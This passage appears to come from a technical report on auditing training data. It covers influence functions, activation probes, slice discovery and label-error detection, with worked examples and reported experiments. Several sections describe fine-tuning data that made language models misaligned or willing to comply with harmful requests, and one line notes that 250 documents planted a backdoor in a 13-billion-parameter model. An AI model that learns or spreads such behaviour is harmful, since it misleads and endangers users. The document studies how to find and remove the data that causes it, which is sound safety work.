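The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Extra weight on a record pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss, −∇ℓ_m. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for the curvature of the average loss. The parameters move only a little in directions where it curves steeply, because a larger move would raise the loss on the other records too much, and further where it is flat. Multiplying by ∇φ converts the move into a change in behaviour. A positive result means that more weight on the record strengthens the behaviour. Each of the N records has a weight of 1/N in the average, so the predicted effect of removing one is −1/N times its influence.

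Take a model with a single parameter θ, which it gives as its answer to every input. It trains on five records with the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and its loss on a record with label y is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, the mean of the labels. On the record labelled 6, the gradient is 2 − 6 = −4. H is 1, because the slope of the loss rises by 1 for every unit of θ. If the behaviour is simply the size of the answer, then φ = θ and ∇φ = 1, so

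influence = −(1 × 1 × −4) = 4

The formula predicts that removing this record will lower the answer by 4/5, from 2 to 1.2. Retraining on the other four records gives 1. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight and this record is a fifth of the data. The error would be negligible for one record in 6,000, but not if we removed 1,200 of them at once.

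The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which may not be true. H also has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers often approximate H with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. Many also fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA adapter, and compute gradients just for those.

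### Cheaper ways to score records

Gradient similarity leaves out H and checks whether a step that lowers the loss on a record would also strengthen the behaviour. This saves a lot of computation but can give the wrong sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇φ = (2, 1) and ∇ℓ_m = (−2, 1). Without H, the score is −(2 × −2 + 1 × 1) = 3, so the record seems to promote the behaviour. But if the loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, then H⁻¹∇ℓ_m is (−0.5, 2) and the influence is −(2 × −0.5 + 1 × 2) = −1, which means the record weakens the behaviour. The two methods still gave similar results in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, with EK-FAC slightly ahead.

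Other methods use activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text. Researchers contrast activations on examples with and without a behaviour to find a direction v that represents it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two scores based on such a direction:

vector filter = vᵀ a(x, y)

projection difference = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) stands for the activations on prompt x with the training answer y, and y′ is the answer the model already gives. The subtraction matters because training on a record that matches the model's existing answers changes the model little. Kowal and colleagues show that both scores roughly approximate influence and can be derived from it by ignoring H and the way records affect each other through shared parameters.

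Concept Influence keeps the gradients and H from the standard formula but measures the behaviour by the strength of v instead of the wording of a particular answer. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The standard formula pointed to groups of training records about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about criminality and conspiracy theories.

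The simplest method is to have a language model read and rate each record. This doesn't require access to the trained model, but the ratings are based only on the records' content, which may not show how each record affects the trained model.

The table combines timings from Kowal and colleagues with prices from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at the interpretability company Goodfire.

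| Method | Time for 1,000 records | Price for 378,000 preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds, plus estimating H | |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds, plus estimating H | |
| Gradient similarity | | about $320 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | |
| Goodfire's activation probe | | about $30 |
| Language model as judge | | $500 |

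The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find 150 suitable prompts, Goodfire's researchers started with 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each from two models, with and without an added instruction. Another model then scored all of the answers, about 3.2 million in total. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so it needed this step too.

### Beating random removal

A high score is only a prediction that a record contributes to the behaviour. To test it, researchers remove the highest-scoring records, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. They also need to retrain a comparison model with the same number of records removed at random, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour no matter which records are missing.

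Rosser and Lee showed why in a July 2026 post. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model became misaligned. They then used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove, and retrained the model on the rest.

| How they chose the 6,000 records to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
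|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Without the random row, influence would seem to have cut misalignment by a third. But random removal achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction.

The table also shows that removing more bad records doesn't always reduce misalignment more. Influence removed slightly more of the bad advice than the change in activations did, yet left twice as much misalignment. Many evaluations count only how many planted records a method finds. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of a Llama 2 model, then looked at the 100 records that each method ranked highest. With their method, which combines activations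 with gradients of the activations, an average of 99.6% of these were planted, compared with 42.5% for the best existing method and 5.6% for influence functions. This is strong evidence that their method can find planted records, but measuring the effect of removing them requires retraining the model.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for influence. But removing records by influence changed the model's misalignment at least as much as removing them by WildGuard.

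### Which bad advice does the most damage?

Paulo and colleagues used only bad advice in their main experiments, so a method could not succeed just by separating bad records from good ones. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which caused emergent misalignment. To measure the misalignment, they asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions ten times each and had another model rate the answers. They also based φ on these ratings, comparing better and worse answers to the same question so that features common to all answers would cancel out.

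They then removed a fifth of the data in different ways, and retrained 12 times for each with different starting values and record orders.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing random examples barely changed the rate, so influence passed the test. The ranking was also informative between its extremes. When the researchers split the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each tenth alone, misalignment generally rose with influence, from about 20 points below the random baseline for the bottom tenth to about 20 points above it for the top tenth.

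But removing the worst fifth left most of the problem in place, probably because the records were redundant. When Paulo and colleagues trained the model on a random 5% of the data, about 295 records, it became slightly more misaligned than with all 5,900. Removing a fifth leaves 4,720 records, 16 times as many as are needed for the full effect. Choosing the 5% by influence could raise the misalignment rate to 60% or lower it to 20%, so even the mildest records did considerable harm on their own. A developer who finds a slice like this should drop all of it, since removing only the worst records would achieve little.

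Influence may partly measure how well a record teaches the bad advice itself. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the records gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. The most influential records also tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident. But choosing records by a judge's ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence, so something else about the records must matter too.

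The rankings transferred only partly between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model were similar, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. When the researchers retrained OLMo using rankings from other models, most of these rankings were worse than OLMo's own at separating the more harmful records from the less harmful ones. A buyer who fine-tunes a different model therefore can't assume that a seller's list of the worst records still applies.

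### Preference pairs that reward the wrong answer

Goodfire's researchers studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted in the preference data of an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most of them, but often complied if the prompt also included a formatting instruction. For example, it never complied with a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words".

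The researchers compared the model from before this stage with the model from after it. For each of their 150 prompts, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. A pair scored high if its difference pointed in that direction. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

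The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the dataset's 378,000, and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers to 120 prompts from real conversations fell by 63%. Random removal served as a control. The probe did better than both the judge and the gradient method, although both beat it when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scores for mathematics and following instructions did not noticeably change.

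Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The researchers see this as a sign that the pairs were systematically mislabelled. Swapping reduced harmful answers more than removing the pairs did, but that is weak evidence of mislabelling by itself, because swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse. The content of the top pairs is stronger evidence.

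The labels came from an automated process. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, another model graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one. Goodfire's researchers looked for the models whose accepted answers appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then removed every pair with an answer from any of the four worst models, which cut harmful answers by 84%.

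This was the largest reduction, but it probably required removing far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of any four models, whereas the researchers removed 8% of the pairs by score. They also tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each gave a different set of four models. The result shows that dropping whole sources can work, but it is weaker evidence that those four models caused the behaviour. A buyer could still use this result, because a dataset's documentation may list which models wrote the answers even if the seller has never scored the records.

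Rewriting the answers in training records also worked better than deleting the records in a study of ordinary fine-tuning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked records by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then altered 2.5% of the data. In four open models, deleting the chosen records or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour in the intended direction by much more than rewriting randomly chosen records did.

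Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in refusals of harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 out of 1 on one safety benchmark after normal fine-tuning, and between 0.81 and 0.83 whichever set of records they deleted, including random ones. When they instead rewrote answers to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.63 for random records and 0.42 for those ranked as most helpful to refusal. A ranking can therefore identify records that matter even when deleting them changes little, perhaps because the model learns the same behaviour from other records.

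### Habits that removal did not change

After their methods worked on the planted financial advice, Rosser and Lee tried them on seven behaviours that OLMo 3 learns in ordinary fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored 25,000 training documents with each method, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

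Refusal was the only habit that the methods could reliably reduce. For most habits, no method did better than removing documents at random. Removing the 10% of documents most associated with saying "your feelings are valid" did not make the model any less likely to say it, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". The probe for ethical frameworks appeared to work, but the resulting model also scored low on the other habits, as if the fine-tuning had barely worked.

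A further experiment, in which Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, suggests why. All the habits except refusal still appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were less common. The model still validated people's feelings even though coding problems don't teach this. Adding the documents flagged for refusal to the coding data was enough to make the model refuse again.

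Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation is that the model had already learned most of the habits before fine-tuning. An earlier training stage included conversations and worked reasoning, which may have given the model a general assistant character that included these habits. Almost any question-and-answer fine-tuning data could then bring out that character. If so, the records that taught the habits were not in the data they searched. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, when they started from a version of the model that had not gone through that earlier stage.

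They also consider the possibility that fine-tuning does teach the habits, but through weak signals spread over nearly all the documents. The coding experiment fits both explanations. Either way, removing a tenth or a quarter of the documents would not weaken the habits much.

To save money, Rosser and Lee used only 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained only an adapter. By their own measure, their model gave a usable answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version of OLMo 3. About half of the answers were therefore of little use for measuring subtle habits, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from filtering. But Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly for its Gemini models too, so the problem isn't limited to this setup.

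### When attribution is likely to work

The results for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are more consistent than they look. Attribution worked when the model had learned the behaviour from a distinct subset of the data, and failed when the model already had the habit or almost any of the data could bring it out. The harmful answers in OLMo 2 appeared during the preference training that Goodfire's researchers examined, and the pairs that encouraged them clearly shared a feature. The risky financial advice was designed as a distinct subset, and refusal in OLMo 3 depended on a recognisable group of documents.

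The comparison between refusal and the other habits is the best evidence for this, because Rosser and Lee tested them all with the same model, data and methods. The comparison with OLMo 2 is weaker evidence, since Goodfire's researchers used preference pairs instead of single answers, had about 15 times as many records, and studied a behaviour that was easier to measure.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) provide some further support in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They planted one of five traits at a time, including cheerfulness, formality and mentions of goblins, by altering 5% of the training data. Removing the words associated with a trait before preference training worked less reliably for broad, diffuse traits, even though the amount of altered data was the same. The parallel is not exact, because they filtered individual words instead of whole records.

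But Paulo and colleagues' results show that removing only part of a harmful slice can fail to eliminate its effect, even when the slice is distinct. If a few hundred records are enough to cause the full effect, a method has to find nearly all of the slice. This may explain why the judge eliminated misalignment in the planted test by removing 97% of the bad advice, while influence removed 71% and left most of the misalignment.

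A developer can check whether a training stage's data is worth searching by testing the model before and after that stage. If the model already showed the behaviour before the stage, the records that taught it are probably in earlier data. Few outsiders can run this test, because most companies release neither earlier model versions nor training data. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, publishes both and says this let researchers trace part of a later loss of refusals in OLMo 3 to individual preference pairs.

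### Different methods flag different records

The best method varied by experiment. The judge worked best on planted financial advice, the activation probe on OLMo 2's preference data, and influence on records that were all bad. This makes some sense, because a judge does well when the harm is visible in the text but has less to distinguish records by when they all look equally harmful.

Kowal and colleagues found a similar limit for the low-compute activation scores. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and tried to remove the records that made the models behave in an "evil" way. These scores did well on bad medical advice and offensive opinions, which resemble the behaviour. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions, which do not resemble it. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets but needed about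 20 times as much compute as the vector filter.

On real data, however, the vector filter performed best, though it needs the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of this improvement may come from training on less data.

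Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured this disagreement in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They applied 12 methods to seven models, each fine-tuned on five different datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, and shared words. For pairs of records, they tested whether one method's scores could predict which record another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for the pairing of shared words and similarity of meaning.

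They did not test which methods were right, and two methods can flag different records and both be useful if many records teach the model the same thing. But the disagreement lets a seller choose between methods, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make about the data. A list of flagged records, or a report that a method flagged none, is therefore weak evidence unless the seller also retrained the model and compared the result with random removal.

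## Can automatic search find bad slices that nobody has named?

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of cases on which a model does badly, without any labels for those groups. They can find failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas data attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. But the data behind a failing group may be good, and some groups look bad only because of how the algorithm chose them.

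### How the search works

Most methods follow the steps that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used to separate X-rays with and without chest drains:

1. Run the model on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record its predictions.
2. Turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features. The numbers can be the model's own internal activations or come from another model.
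3. Group cases with similar embeddings into clusters.
4. Compare the error rate in each cluster with the rate elsewhere.
5. Have an expert look at the worst clusters and describe what their members share.

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind*, clusters the model's own activations separately within each labelled class. This is sensible because a model's predictions depend only on its activations, so two subgroups of a class with a large gap in accuracy must also differ in their activations. GEORGE then retrains the model to do well on its worst cluster. On four image tasks, this cut the error rate in the worst true subgroup by an average of 22%, compared with 51% when the researchers supplied the true subgroups.

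The trace can be hard to find, though. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE makes extra clusters and filters out the doubtful ones. With too many clusters, some are spurious and the worst result looks worse than it should. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that learned features often suppress the irregularities that make a model fail.

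Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced Domino, which takes its embeddings from models such as CLIP that learned from images paired with text. Domino can therefore attempt step 5 itself by finding the phrase closest to a cluster. It also uses the labels and predictions when it forms clusters, so each one tends to contain a single kind of mistake. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on 1,235 slices that they knew to be weak because the cases were rare, mislabelled or affected by a shortcut. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

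On ordinary photographs, embeddings from a separate model worked much better than the model's own activations. The difference was smaller for slices involving shortcuts, probably because a model that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain internally. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices.

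Some methods use language models to propose or build slices. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads sentences about the images and suggests attributes that might matter. The method then checks whether the error rate is higher on images that lack each attribute. *GH-ESD* (2025) also proposes patterns and tests them, but for single objects within an image. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the user instead describes a slice they suspect is a problem, and a language model picks out the records that belong to it.

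People can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which of a toxic-comment classifier's mistakes an annotator should check for a shared pattern. On several slices, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available slice-membership labels.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age band or image quality from the image and calibrates those predictions on a small set of fully documented cases. Its groups have names from the start, but it can find only groups defined by attributes somebody has listed. The researchers combined CAPRA with five training methods on eye, skin and chest images. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) fell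 in four. With one method on chest X-rays, both measures fell.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, fitted 15 clusters on a tenth of the images, and used them to sort another 22,281. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 when they grouped the same images by recorded facts such as sex, age, race and other findings.

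They then looked for recorded facts that were unusually common in each discovered group. The way the image was taken mattered most, especially whether it was a front or side view. Among front views, it mattered whether the rays passed from back to front (PA) or front to back (AP), which makes the heart look larger. Demographics mattered less. Sex was mildly associated with five groups, and only one ethnicity was significantly associated with any group. Some groups remained partly or wholly unexplained.

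The table shows five of the groups. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

| Group | Main features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, PA view | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
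| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A2 | Side views, otherwise unexplained | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| A0 | High body mass index, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The worst group, A5, consists almost entirely of images that the model flagged. This is partly a product of the clustering rule, which favours the cluster j with the highest value of

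p_j × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here p_j is the cluster's share of the images, z is the image's embedding, ŷ is the model's prediction, and γ controls how much the prediction counts. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same collection, used a γ of 10. At that setting, if two clusters fit an image equally well but the model's prediction for it is twice as common in one, that cluster gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. A rule like this tends to group flagged images together whether or not anything is wrong with the model.

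Any group of flagged images has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, so A5's figures of 0.98 and 0.02 are not evidence of a fault. Its low accuracy is mostly a matter of class balance. About 61% of the images in A5 show an enlarged heart, compared with roughly 15% of all test images, and the model is much worse at catching enlarged hearts than at clearing normal ones. With its usual sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy on a group with this mix would be

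0.61 × 0.47 + 0.39 × 0.94 ≈ 0.65

Class balance thus accounts for about 22 points of the 26-point gap between A5 and the whole test set. Because the model flags nearly everything in A5, its accuracy there is roughly the share of its flags that are correct. The rounded figures for the whole test set imply that roughly 60% of all its flags are correct, so its flags in A5 are about as reliable as its flags overall.

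A5 also had the only statistically significant gap in AUC. Class balance can't explain that gap, but the selection of images may explain part of it. A5 contains mostly images with high scores, so the model has a narrower range of scores with which to rank them. Comparing A5 with randomly chosen images that have the same spread of scores would show how much of the gap comes from this narrower range.

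Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, barely wider than the range for recorded facts. Without A9 and A10 as well, it ranges from 0.83 to 0.92, which is narrower than for recorded facts. The claim that discovery exposes larger gaps in accuracy therefore depends on groups with many positive predictions. The 2025 study supports this objection, because the gaps grew as γ increased. Its most extreme group had 721 harmless skin lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%, which is possible only if the model flagged nearly all of the harmless lesions.

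The objection is weakest for the gap in A2, where sensitivity and specificity are both below average. A surplus of positive or negative predictions would raise one and lower the other. When Bissoto and colleagues repeated the clustering with embeddings from a biomedical model, they again found a group of side views with below-average sensitivity (0.43) and specificity (0.90). But A2's specificity is only slightly low and its gap in AUC was not significant, so the gap is worth investigating but is not yet an established failure.

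A0 is less convincing. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with its characteristics for manual review, because the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts in A0. But the model caught 48% of them among all men and 47% among all patients with severe obesity, about the same as its overall rate. Neither characteristic alone explains the failure, and a rule based on them might send the wrong patients for review.

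The researchers also retrained the model to do better on A10, where they had noticed many pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images were annotated for pacemakers, so the gain could be chance. The model's balanced accuracy on the whole test set was also 70%, so by this measure it was no worse on pacemaker cases before retraining.

The method did pass a test with a known answer. Bissoto and colleagues added bright lines and hospital tags to X-rays so that both became shortcuts to the diagnosis. Without labels for either, the clustering separated the four combinations and recovered the model's accuracy on each. These shortcuts were strong and artificial, and subtler faults may be harder to find.

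Mislabelled slices seem to be especially hard to find. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three kinds of fault in chest X-ray data and measured how many of the top ten images in the best cluster had the planted feature. As a baseline, they used the share of all the model's mistakes that had that feature.

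| Planted fault | Clustering on images alone | All mistakes together |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | 62% | 30% |
| Shortcut | 57% | 47% |
| Wrong labels | 67% | 67% |

Adding written reports or recorded facts sometimes helped, but only three of seven combinations beat the baseline for wrong labels.

### Searching for wrong labels directly

A buyer with the training data can look for wrong labels record by record. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that record. To get a prediction for every record, the researchers split the dataset into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three.

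The method then sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class on records with that label. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for letters and 0.8 for memos, and a page labelled "letter" gets a probability of 0.1 for letter and 0.85 for memo. Only the memo probability reaches its threshold, so the method counts the page as a likely memo. If several classes reach their thresholds, it picks the most probable one. Separate thresholds keep the method from wrongly assigning records to a class just because the model is always overconfident about that class.

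The counts form a table of given labels against estimated true labels. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Given label | Likely letters | Likely memos | Below both thresholds | Estimated true letters | Estimated true memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (1,000 pages) | 600 | 200 | 200 | 750 | 250 |
| Memo (1,000 pages) | 45 | 855 | 100 | 50 | 950 |

The last two columns scale the counts up so that each row adds up to 1,000. The method estimates that 300 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and it can list 245 suspect labels for a person to check. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues used such a table to estimate that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

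Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so every memo is equally likely to be labelled "letter". A bad slice breaks this assumption. In case B from the first section, 60% of the labels in the slice were wrong. If those errors all swap the same true class for the same wrong one and the slice is recognisable, each of the four models learns the wrong rule from the three quarters of the data it trains on. Its predictions for the remaining quarter then agree with the wrong labels, and the method may flag the correct 40% instead.

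This happens with real errors too. Larson and Leach note that the best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, although about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model with that score must repeat most of the wrong labels, so checking for disagreement between model and label would miss most of the errors. Larson and Leach instead compared every page with written criteria for each category. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that how well such detectors work depends heavily on the dataset and the type of error.

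*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that can find wrong labels even after a model has memorised them. The method looks at which parameters a record would change if the model trained on it again. It compares this pattern with the average for each class, then flags the record if it fits another label better. On photographs where about 40% of the human labels were wrong, the method found 61% to 72% of the errors in ten-class data and 31% to 45% in hundred-class data. At least 94% of its flags were correct.

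Removing the flagged records and retraining raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 image experiments, while removing the same number of random records changed it by no more than two points. Confident learning gave similar gains but needed four extra training runs. The newer method lets a seller send a buyer a few numbers per record instead of the data, although the buyer must trust the seller to compute them honestly. Because the method relies on class averages, it will probably work poorly when most labels in a class are wrong.

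### Convincing slices and chance findings

After an algorithm finds a slice, someone still has to work out what its examples have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. Some sets came from Domino, some came from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and some contained random mistakes. The researchers then gathered images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its usual level for that object.

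They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than random.

Descriptions that fitted most of a slice's photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group, so a slice might contain many missed trains in snow even if the model finds most snowy trains. Only a quarter of the slices got the same description from all three students who viewed them.

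A search can also turn up false leads by chance. If a model does equally well on 15 groups and a buyer runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.33% here. Bissoto and colleagues used this correction for their comparisons. The problem is worse in small samples, and *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that many slices in them may look bad by chance.

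The remedy is to confirm each slice on fresh data. *SubROC* (2025) searches for weak groups in one part of a dataset and tests them in another, where it compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. This comparison would have removed most of A5's gap in accuracy. But *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out that a second dataset alone doesn't solve the multiple-testing problem. If 100 groups have no real weakness, there is still about a 22% chance that at least one looks weak at the 5% significance level on both datasets. The second round therefore needs a correction for the number of groups it tests.

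New data also can't fix a bias in the clustering rule. Bissoto and colleagues sorted new images into their clusters, but A5 still filled up with flagged images because the rule again used the model's predictions. A safer method is to write down a description, such as "side views", collect new cases that fit it without looking at the predictions, and measure the error rate on them.

### Is the model wrong, or the data?

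A confirmed slice shows where the model and the test labels disagree, but not which of them is wrong or whether the training data caused the problem. To find out, experts need to relabel a sample of the slice's records from both the training and the test data. For example, the second reading of the MURA X-rays showed that the model's weakest group also had the least accurate labels.

| Training labels | Test labels | Likely explanation | Next step |
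|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The cases are rare or hard, or the model relies on a shortcut | Collect more cases or test for the shortcut |
| Often wrong | Mostly right | Bad training data | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Mostly right | Often wrong | The model may be better than its score | Correct the test labels and rescore |
| Often wrong | Often wrong | Bad data that the test may hide | Correct both, then retrain and rescore |

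Before drawing the training sample, a buyer must find the same slice in the training data, using either the clustering rule or a written description and a tool like Yang and colleagues'. The sample should include records on which the model and the label agree, because the model's answer looks correct when the label contains the same mistake. The experts should not see the original label or the model's prediction. They should also relabel some records from outside the slice for comparison, since experts disagree with some labels in every part of the data. The next section covers how many records this takes.

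## How many training records must an auditor inspect, and which ones?

The number of records an auditor must inspect depends on how small the slice is and whether the auditor can draw records from it directly. Finding a small slice by random sampling can take thousands or millions of records. If the dataset marks which records belong to the slice, about a hundred are enough to measure its error rate.

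### The chance of missing a slice

Suppose a slice holds a share p of the records. One record drawn at random misses it with probability 1 − p. If the sample is a small part of the dataset, the draws are nearly independent, so the probability that all n records miss the slice is

(1 − p)^n

If a slice makes up a fraction p of the records, a random sample of n records misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one member, this probability must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. For a slice with 0.1% of the records, an auditor must inspect 2,995 random records.

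The same formula shows that finding no bad documents in a small sample rules out little. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which introduces a collection of Somali web text, reports that a native speaker approved all 20 documents in a random sample. If a tenth of the collection were bad, a sample of 20 would still contain no bad documents 12% of the time. The sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including a bad document only if more than about 14% of the collection were bad.

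An auditor can also inspect records from a bad slice without noticing that the slice is bad. In case B from the first section, the slice had 0.5% of the records, and 60% of its labels were wrong. A random sample of 598 records has a 95% chance of including at least one record from that slice. On average, it includes about three, two of them with wrong labels, plus about four wrong labels from elsewhere. The auditor therefore sees about six errors, the same number expected if a 1% error rate were spread evenly over the dataset.

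To measure the error rate in a slice, the auditor needs enough of its members. The usual formula is

n = z² q(1 − q) / d²

where q is the error rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows q in advance, but q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, so that value is a safe choice. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 97 records.

| Slice's share of the dataset | Random records for a 95% chance of seeing one member | Random records that contain 97 members on average | Records needed when sampling the slice directly |
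|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,940 | 97 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 19,400 | 97 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97,000 | 97 |
| 0.00016% | about 1.9 million | about 61 million | 97 |

The last row is the share of the training text at which 250 documents still planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. The last column never changes, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of records read and hardly at all on the size of the slice. (If a slice has fewer than 97 members, the auditor can read them all.)

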